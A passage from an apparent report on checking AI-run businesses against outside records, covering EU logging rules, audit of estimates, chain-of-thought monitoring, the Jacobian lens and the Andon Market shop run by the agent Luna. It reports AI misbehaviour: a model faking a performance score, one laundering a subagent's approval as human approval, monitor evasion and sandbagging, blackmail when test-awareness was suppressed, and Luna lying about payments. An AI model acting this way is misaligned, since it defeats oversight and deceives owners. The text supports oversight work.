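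| 2 | A signed log with fingerprints witnessed by outsiders | The provider invents an entry before fixing the fingerprint |
| 3 | A record made under attested execution | Someone breaks the secure hardware and forges records |

A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. An attested payment record therefore can't raise the grade of a conclusion that also depends on the agent's own account of why it paid.

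Even under attested execution, SWE-agent's log would omit the refused calls. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to carry a separate statement of whether the observation finished, which events it was meant to cover, and what it excluded and why. They cite a web-monitoring service whose reader stopped at 8,388,608 bytes on 74 addresses. A fingerprint of such a reading can be valid even though it covers only part of the page.

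The scale can also mislead a checker who distrusts the firm more than its suppliers. A model provider's ordinary log gets grade 1, while the firm's own log can reach grade 2 with outside checkpoints. But the provider's log may be more useful for finding calls the firm left out, because the firm doesn't write it.

### What EU law requires of logs

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to the National Law Review. The new dates depend on the kind of system, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains:

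- from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services;
- from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Whether an AI-run firm has to comply depends on what its agents do. An agent that screens job applicants in Europe would probably count as high-risk, but one that only sets coffee prices probably would not.

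Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the article requires logging but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. According to Zhao, it also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A firm could apparently meet this duty with a log that only its own harness writes.

Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. In September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft. A separate internet draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records. The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not settings such as an email's recipient, so a checker would have trouble matching the agent's log to the mail gateway's. Zhao wants future guidance to name a second writer for each important kind of action and to have firms routinely compare the two records.

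## Reasons, plans and estimates, which exist only inside

Suppose the agent that runs a coffee-machine shop drops its supplier and signs with another. Both suppliers know about the change, and the bank sees where the money now goes, but none of them knows why the agent switched.

### A test for internal facts

A fact is inherently internal if no outsider would learn it in the ordinary course of dealing with the organization. A contract that a firm hides from its auditor is secret but not inherently internal, because the counterparty also has a copy.

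| Question about the shop | What outsiders know anyway | What only the shop has |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it change supplier? | The contracts and the payments | The reason |
| What will it do next year? | Leases and orders it has already signed | Plans it hasn't acted on |
| How much will customers fail to pay? | What each customer owes and has paid | The estimate |
| Which agent did which task? | Emails and payments in the shop's name | The division of work |

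The division of work is the easiest of these to move outside. The owner could give each agent its own login at the bank and the mail company, which would then record the login behind each payment or email. Those records wouldn't show whether an agent had another agent do its thinking. The reason for an action can't be moved outside in a similar way, because an agent can make up its mind without going through an outsider.

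### An expected loss, tested three ways

Auditors dealt with internal facts long before AI agents, because company accounts contain many estimates. Under New Zealand's edition of the international standard, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 540 (Revised)* (2018), managers have to estimate an amount when they can't observe it directly. A common example is the money that customers will never pay. Customers can confirm what they owe, but not how much they will collectively fail to pay.

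PCAOB's *AS 2501* gives the auditor three ways to test an estimate, alone or in combination. The auditor can test how the company made it, make a separate estimate, or look at what happened afterwards. The international rule, IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, has the same three.

Suppose customers owe the shop €1,000,000 on 31 December, and its agent expects to lose €20,000 of that. The agent sorted the debts by how late they were and applied a loss rate to each group. It says the rates come from the shop's last three years.

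| Debts | Amount owed | Agent's loss rate | Agent's expected loss | Rate in bank records | Loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | €800,000 | 0.5% | €4,000 | 1% | €8,000 |
| Up to 90 days late | €150,000 | 4% | €6,000 | 8% | €12,000 |
| More than 90 days late | €50,000 | 20% | €10,000 | 40% | €20,000 |
| Total | €1,000,000 | | €20,000 | | €40,000 |

To test whether the agent put the debts in the right groups, the auditor asks a sample of customers what they owe and when it was due. The auditor then compares three years of invoices with the bank statements and finds that customers defaulted twice as often as the agent's rates imply. Perhaps the agent left out customers it had given more time. Outsiders hold most of the data behind the €20,000 figure, though not the figure itself.

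**Making a separate estimate.** Future rates may differ from past ones, so the auditor uses ranges of 0.8–1.2%, 6–10% and 30–50% for the three groups. The expected loss is then between €30,400 and €49,600, so the agent's figure of €20,000 is at least €10,400 too low. Under AS 2501 the range may include only reasonable outcomes, so the auditor can't widen it to include the agent's figure. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on the company's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. The auditor can guard against this by choosing the ranges before looking at the agent's rates.

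**Waiting for the outcome.** By the end of March, the bank has received €930,000 of the money, so at most €70,000 can still go unpaid, and some of that will probably arrive. One customer who owed €12,000 went bankrupt in February. That loss supports a higher estimate if the business was already failing in December, but not if a fire destroyed its premises in January, because later events count only as far as they reflect conditions on the date of the estimate.

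A single estimate that turns out too low proves little, so auditors also look at how earlier estimates turned out. If the agent's estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that eight quarterly estimates in a row are all too low is

(1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4%

This assumes the quarters are independent, but a recession could make several estimates too low without any bias. Under AS 2501, the auditor also looks for bias across all of a company's estimates together. That matters more when one model makes all of them, because it may repeat the same error in each.

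### Plans and the means to carry them out

Some estimates depend on what a company intends to do. If the shop plans to use a €50,000 van for ten years, it can record an expense of €5,000 a year. If it plans to scrap the van after two years, the expense is €25,000 a year. For assumptions like this, AS 2501 directs the auditor to consider the company's record of carrying out its past intentions, its written plans, its stated reasons, and its ability to carry out the plan.

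Outsiders can confirm much of what determines whether the shop can carry out its plan. The bank knows whether the shop can afford to keep running the van, and if the plan depends on other companies, the auditor can ask them whether they have committed to it.

Written plans are weaker evidence in an AI-run firm than in a human-run one. Several people attend a human board meeting, and any of them might contradict the minutes. An agent can write a budget and a year's worth of minutes in a few moments, and make them agree with the plan. The firm's past record also helps less if the owner has since replaced the model or changed its instructions, because the new agent didn't make the old promises.

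### An agent's account of its own reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the closest thing to a record of an agent's reasons. If the shop's agent writes that it will switch suppliers because the new one is cheaper, an outside archive can preserve those words, but they are still a statement by the agent being checked.

The text can be wrong even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and colleagues, cites a 2025 study in which a model's description of how it added numbers had little to do with how it reached the result. The commentary notes that people also make up explanations for their own behavior.

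In 2025 many researchers nevertheless thought reading the chain of thought was a useful way to catch misbehavior. According to the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, an OpenAI paper from that year used 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor could predict a model's behavior from its reasoning. The paper found leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and reading the reasoning worked much better than watching actions alone. Another 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

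The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's definition of monitorability as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior. This is narrower than whether the chain of thought gives the real reason, since a model could admit what it did and still misstate why.

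OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. The score rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI tested Astra both with and without pushing it to evade its monitors. When pushed, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

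OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. The overview doesn't explain how much those flags depend on the chain of thought. If they depend on it heavily, a model that reveals less of its misbehavior there would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

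Astra's design may make this worse in later models. It is a looped transformer, which can run its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes a word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

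A checker who has a copy of the model and everything the agent read before its decision can test a stated reason by experiment. If the shop's agent says it chose the new supplier on price, the checker can run the decision 100 times with the real prices and 100 times with the prices swapped. If the agent picks the same supplier about 95 times in each set, price didn't decide the choice. The checker can then change other details, such as an offer in the supplier's email to pay for the agent's computing. Nobody can rerun a human manager's decision this way. The test depends on the firm supplying the inputs truthfully, and the agent may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

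### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also look inside the model instead of reading what it writes. In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for this by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, h, represents its current state. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect the model's final layer, for the current word and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J for each layer. They then compute, leaving out a rescaling step,

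word scores = W × J × h

where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final state into words. The words with the highest scores are those that the state tends to make the model say sooner or later, even if it never says them in this case. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens.

The words the lens shows can influence the model's answer. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" while the model worked, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

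Two cases from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 resemble problems an AI-run firm could have. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In the other, the model got a subagent to approve its own action and then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud", but a log that recorded only the approval would have looked normal.

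The readings are still hard to interpret. The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other. The word "leverage" might appear because the model is considering blackmail or because it is rejecting it. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and well-practiced behavior may not show up. Gurnee and colleagues don't think the method is enough for monitoring on its own.

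Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. In his part of Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, he expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications support the method, but they can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude, whose weights are private.

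To get independent evidence from the lens, an outsider therefore needs the model's weights, to calculate J, and its internal states during the decision in question. Calculating J is manageable, since Nanda found that ten short prompts were enough for a usable lens. With the weights, the outsider can also recreate the internal states by running the same text through the model again, but that text may have to come from the firm's own log.

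If the firm rents a closed model, only the AI company can take the reading. That company is independent of the firm, but it isn't a neutral judge of its own model, and its training may have changed what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its internal states during ordinary tasks. The model's behavior also improved, so the training changed more than the readings. But a developer could presumably train a model to keep incriminating words out of the readings without making it behave better.

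### Auditors with access to the inside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep access to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Depending on the audit, this could include model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1, the best of current practice, would be the starting point for advanced AI generally, and level 2 would be a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and the paper describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

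An auditor with this access could read an agent's chain of thought, apply the lens and rerun the agent's decisions. But the company still holds the records and decides what the auditor can see, unless the law or a contract gives the auditor a right to them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's outside investigators could request data but not search for it themselves.

The proposal would need changes to suit an AI-run firm. There may be few staff to interview, and an agent's answers are further statements by the party being audited. Findings also go out of date quickly, since the firm could replace the model as soon as the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change, but someone outside the firm would have to notice the change.

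### Forecasts deposited before the outcome

An owner who can't check what an agent believes can still stop it from changing its account later. The agent deposits its forecast or plan with an outsider, in full or as a fingerprint, before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose the shop faces 20 lawsuits, and its agent deposits a forecast that each has a 10% chance of ending in a loss. The courts publish their judgments, so the outcomes come from outsiders too. If the shop loses six cases, the forecast looks poor, because with independent cases and a true chance of 10%, the shop would lose six or more only about 1.1% of the time.

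The checker can also score the forecasts. One common method, the Brier score, averages

(p − o)²

over all the cases, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The agent scores 0.25, the same as if it had written 50% for every case. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21.

The score gives an agent some reason to be honest. If it believes that the true chance is q but writes p, its expected score is

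(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when the agent writes the probability it believes (p = q), so writing 10% while believing 30% adds 0.04. But an agent that needs a low estimate of its legal losses to get a loan may accept that penalty. The deposit puts only the agent's statement outside its control, not its belief.

Deposits also need some rules to prevent cheating:

- **One forecast per question.** There are 1,024 possible combinations of wins and losses in ten lawsuits. An agent could deposit a fingerprint of each and later reveal only the right one. The outsider should accept one deposit for each question or keep the readable text.
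- **A precise question.** "Sales will be strong" can't fail. The forecast should name a figure, a date and the outsider whose record will settle it.
- **An outcome the agent can't arrange.** If the agent forecasts €100,000 in sales, it can reach the target by buying from its own shop.

A deposited plan works the same way. If the shop deposits a plan to open a second branch by June, the owner can see in July whether it did. The shop may have a good reason for not opening it, such as a rise in rents. A landlord can confirm the rise, but whether it was the real reason is again an internal question. The deposit also can't reveal a plan that the agent never wrote down.

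### Whether conduct is enough

The agent's reasons often don't matter much to an owner. If the shop pays a fair price and the machines arrive, it makes little difference why the agent chose the supplier. This suggests writing rules about conduct rather than reasons. A rule that the agent must buy from the cheapest of three suppliers is easier to check than a rule that it must choose in good faith, because the suppliers can confirm their quotations.

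Some rules depend on the reason for a decision. Suppose the agent rejects a 58-year-old job applicant. The rejection may be lawful if the reason was her lack of experience and unlawful if it was her age, and the email to her may be the same either way. By the same-records lemma, a checker who has only records that fit both explanations can't establish which is true. With several hundred applicants, the checker could compare how often the agent rejects older and younger people with similar experience, but two applicants are too few to show a pattern. Zhao accepts a similar limit for human approvals, where complete records can show that a person approved an email but not what that person understood or intended.

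Good conduct can also depend on circumstances that later change. Gurnee and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them its written reasoning described the scenario as a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognizing a test, that rate fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds, but an owner who had seen only the first 180 runs would have had no warning of the blackmail attempts.

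Conduct can also come too late to serve as useful evidence. If an agent plans to empty the shop's account, the transfer may be the bank's first record of the plan. Reading the agent's reasoning might reveal the plan earlier, but Astra's results make this risky to rely on. A bank that requires the owner's approval for large transfers can stop the payment without knowing why the agent wants to make it.

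## An AI-run shop checked against outside records

A profit statement reduces a month of an agent's conduct to a few figures, and different outsiders keep records for different lines of it. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the agent Luna manages, is small enough that its statement can be examined line by line, and the press has published some of its figures.

### The shop and its reported losses

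Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, opened the shop on 1 April 2026 to test whether an AI agent, Luna, could run a real business. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna's only instruction was to turn the money into a profitable business (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, relaying a New York Times report). Luna chose the stock. Customers tell Luna over a corded phone what they want to buy, and Luna enters the sale on an iPad with a card reader (NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*).

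The shop's website has called it "AI-owned" and carried a motto signed "Luna, Owner". The landlord could correct these claims from its copy of the lease, which Andon Labs signed. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. People played a large part in the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). An Andon Labs staffer told Luna to "think about if this is really the right fit", which chief executive Lukas Petersson admitted was a leading question (*In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, Mint, relaying TIME). Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation.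 These details come from logs that Andon Labs chose to share. A remaining employee confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires (*The First Human Fired by AI*, 2026), but shop employees would not normally see Luna's exchanges with the lab.

The published financial figures are hard to reconcile. By April the shop had lost $13,000, but Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, has said that Luna "is making a profit" (ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*). Entrepreneur reported that the shop was "down $62,000" after about four months. The latest published balance, from August, is $61,186, a loss of $38,814 in five months.

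Both of the later figures could be right if the larger one includes costs that Andon Labs paid from other accounts. Or someone may have mistaken the money left for the money lost, since the two numbers are nearly the same. If the shop's account paid the five months' rent of $37,500, only $1,314 of the drop is left for stock, furniture, wages and everything else that sales didn't cover. That seems too little, so Andon Labs probably paid some costs from elsewhere. The bank could confirm the balance, but not which costs belong to the shop.

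Soon after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The shop has since missed that target, and Luna can't alter the forecast recorded in KTVU's report.

### A payment account that did not exist

Entrepreneur reports that when one employee forgot her credit card and asked Luna for a small advance on her pay, Luna immediately offered to send the money over Venmo, a payment app, although it had no account. Luna has also lied about what it had done at the store, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

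Anthropic's model Claude made similar errors in Project Vend, an earlier experiment in which it ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. *AI shop test backfires* reports that Claude made up a conversation and a location, and ordered 40 tungsten cubes that it mostly sold at a loss.

Outsiders can easily refute a false claim about a payment. Venmo records who holds an account. If Luna had entered the advance in the books as paid, the bank statement would show no payment, and the employee would still be waiting for her money.

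It is harder to check who made a decision. When someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's, Andon Market responded on its website with Luna's own account, in *On Running a Real Business*. Luna wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that week, and deals to sell art on consignment. The suppliers and artists could confirm these dealings, but they may not know whether Luna or a person at Andon Labs approved them.

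### A month's profit statement

The table shows an imaginary month at a shop like Andon Market. Only the rent is a reported cost. The sales figure assumes 30 days at $500 a day, the amount Luna estimated the shop needs to break even (bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg). The other amounts are invented, and the example assumes the shop pays every bill, including wages, from its account.

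| Line | Amount | Source of the figure | Outsider who records it | How far the record settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sales | $15,000 | Luna's break-even estimate | Card processor, bank | Fixed |
| Card fees | −$450 | Invented | Card processor | Fixed |
| Cost of goods sold | −$6,000 | Invented | Suppliers, for purchases only | Bounded |
| Spoilage, theft and giveaways | −$600 | Invented | Nobody | Bounded |
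| Rent | −$7,500 | Reported | Landlord, bank | Fixed |
| Wages | −$6,800 | Invented | Payroll company, staff, bank | Fixed |
| Electricity | −$300 | Invented | Power company, bank | Fixed |
| Loss for the month | −$6,650 | | | |
| Luna's reason for each price | No amount | Luna | Nobody | Free |

Without the wages, the shop would end the month $150 ahead. Luna may have left wages out of its estimate, but these figures are invented, and different ones would give a different answer.

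An outsider can state the exact amount of a fixed line in the accounts. Whether the payroll company counts as an outsider depends on whom the owner or reader distrusts. Andon Labs employs the staff, so its payroll records are a good check on Luna but a weaker one on Andon Labs itself. A reporter who doubted the company would do better to ask the employees what they earn.

The two bounded lines depend on the stock. Suppose the shop began the month with goods that cost $9,000, bought $7,000 more, and ended with $9,400. The suppliers can confirm the purchases, and an independent stock count can confirm what is left, so goods costing $6,600 left the shelves. The outside records don't show how many of those goods customers paid for, because the card processor records a $14 payment but not whether it was for a candle or a book.

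A checker can still set limits on how much stock was lost or given away. If everything in the shop costs between 30% and 50% of its price, then the goods sold for $15,000 cost the shop between $4,500 and $7,500. Goods that cost $6,600 left the shelves, so spoilage, theft and giveaways together account for at most $2,100. Luna's figure of $600 is within that limit, but this doesn't confirm it, since a figure of $1,500 would also fit.

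No outside record limits what Luna can say about why it set a price. The shop opened without price tags, and customers had to ask Luna what things cost. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna was "possibly picking prices out of thin air". If Luna says it charges $14 for a candle because it doubles the cost, the supplier can confirm that the candle cost $7. The explanation would then fit the price, but Luna might have picked the price first.

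### Adding $3,000 to the sales

Suppose Luna reports sales of $18,000 instead of $15,000 and changes nothing else. The loss shrinks from $6,650 to $3,650.

The card processor's monthly total and the bank statement both show the change directly. The processor actually paid the shop $14,550 after fees, and the shop paid out $21,600 for goods, rent, wages and electricity, so the balance fell by $7,050. (The loss is $400 smaller than that because the shop ended the month with $400 more stock.) If the shop had made another $3,000 in sales, the balance would have fallen by only $4,050.

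Luna would then have to explain where the $3,000 went, and each explanation involves another witness:

- **Customers paid in cash.** The cash should be in the till, where an employee can count it.
- **Customers haven't paid yet.** Luna has to name them, and the checker can ask them.
- **The shop spent it on more stock.** The suppliers should have billed $10,000 instead of $7,000, and the shelves should hold $3,000 more.

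Extra profit in the accounts has to appear as more cash, more stock, more money owed to the shop, or less money that the shop owes. The last is the easiest to fake. If the shop sells a $100 print on consignment and owes the artist $60, Luna can leave out the debt. The payment processor's record of the $100 sale is still correct. The artist would expose the omission if asked, but the checker may not know that the artist exists.

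The processor's daily totals can also test reports that don't mention money. The shop once closed for three days because Luna had scheduled nobody to work, according to NDTV. If Luna had reported a normal week, three days without payments would have been hard to explain.

### Two changes that no outside record exposes

Suppose Luna gave away $500 of the $600 in missing goods and the other $100 was food that spoiled, but Luna reports the $500 as shoplifting. The card sales, supplier bills, stock count, bank balance and total loss are the same as if Luna had reported the giveaways. But the owner may now pay for a security guard when it would be better to tell Luna to stop giving things away.

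AI-run shops have given away products and had stock spoil. *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that Claude gave away products in Project Vend, and that a vending machine Andon Labs and Anthropic ran in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom was quickly manipulated. At the café Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, the agent in charge struggled with tomatoes that went bad too fast (Willison, 2026).

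The people who received the free goods know what happened, but nobody has a list of them. The best witness is probably an employee. One told the Times that she watches for shoplifters, so she might notice that the reported thefts don't match what she saw. The security cameras could also help if someone other than Luna controls the recordings.

Relabeling the giveaways doesn't change the loss, but some other undetectable changes do. Luna once ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the shop's bathroom and then listed them for sale. Suppose they cost $200. If they are bathroom supplies, the $200 becomes an expense as the staff use them. If they are merchandise, the shop has a $200 asset until someone buys them. The supplier's record of the order, the bank's record of the payment, and a stock count would be the same either way.

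The right figure for the covers depends on what the shop intends to do with them and whether anyone would buy them. Both are internal questions of the kind any estimate raises. The candles, which Luna kept ordering, raise the same difficulty. If $1,000 worth of them will never sell, the shop has lost $1,000 that doesn't appear in the suppliers' bills or the stock count. Later counts would show the candles still there, but only after the owner had relied on the earlier statements.

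### How many witnesses share one model

So far the outsiders have been separate companies that use ordinary software and staff. If the suppliers, the bookkeeper and the owner's reviewers are instead all AI agents running on the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling to measure this. Suppose n witnesses each judge the same question and each is wrong with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one witness's mistake says nothing about another's and 1 if they are always wrong together. The variance of the share of witnesses who are wrong is

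p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m fully independent witnesses it would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent witnesses that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine witnesses and r = 0.5, this is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8

Adding more witnesses barely helps when the correlation between them is r = 0.5. A hundred such witnesses are worth 1.98 independent ones, and no number can be worth more than 1/r = 2. Reducing the correlation helps far more, since nine witnesses with r = 0.1 are worth five independent ones.

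Using models from different companies may not reduce the correlation much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation (r) of about 0.44. Those judges were evaluating other models' output, so the figure may not apply to invoices or delivery notes.

The paper also has a model that shows what a shared blind spot does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault falls into a blind spot of the common model, so that every agent running on it misses the fault. Otherwise each agent misses it independently 10% of the time. The chance that all k agents miss the fault is

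0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵏ

One agent misses a fault 14.5% of the time, and nine agents all miss it 5% of the time. Two reviewers who each miss 14.5% of faults, but whose errors are independent, would both miss it only about 2.1% of the time, less often than the nine agents.

That last figure is optimistic. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Using a reviewer from the same model family as Luna also adds a risk beyond honest error, because a hidden instruction in an invoice that tricks Luna will tend to trick the reviewer too.

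The formula applies when several outside records cover the same fact, but most lines in the shop's statement have only one or two. The landlord, the power company and the card processor each cover a different line, so counting them tells us little about how well any one line is checked. Sales appear in both the processor's and the bank's records, but the bank records only what the processor paid out. If the processor missed a sale, the bank would miss it too, even with no AI model involved.

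Sharing a model matters most when agents have to interpret something, such as whether a consignment contract makes the shop pay for a stolen print or whether an employee should be fired. According to Andon Labs, Luna used Claude Opus 4.8 when it decided to fire the employee, and most other models would have made the same decision (The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026)). If that is right, asking several other models to review the dismissal would have added little. The company's posts don't describe a test of whether other models would have agreed, and other accounts of the shop name different models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and unspecified Google models. To choose an independent reviewer, a checker would first have to establish which model Luna ran on that day.

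Andon Labs monitors the agents that run its vending machines for misbehavior such as deception and scamming customers (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). If an owner leaves this monitoring to another AI agent, a person can still check a sample. A person doesn't run on the same model as Luna, and at a shop this size the owner could phone a few suppliers each week and ask what they had billed.
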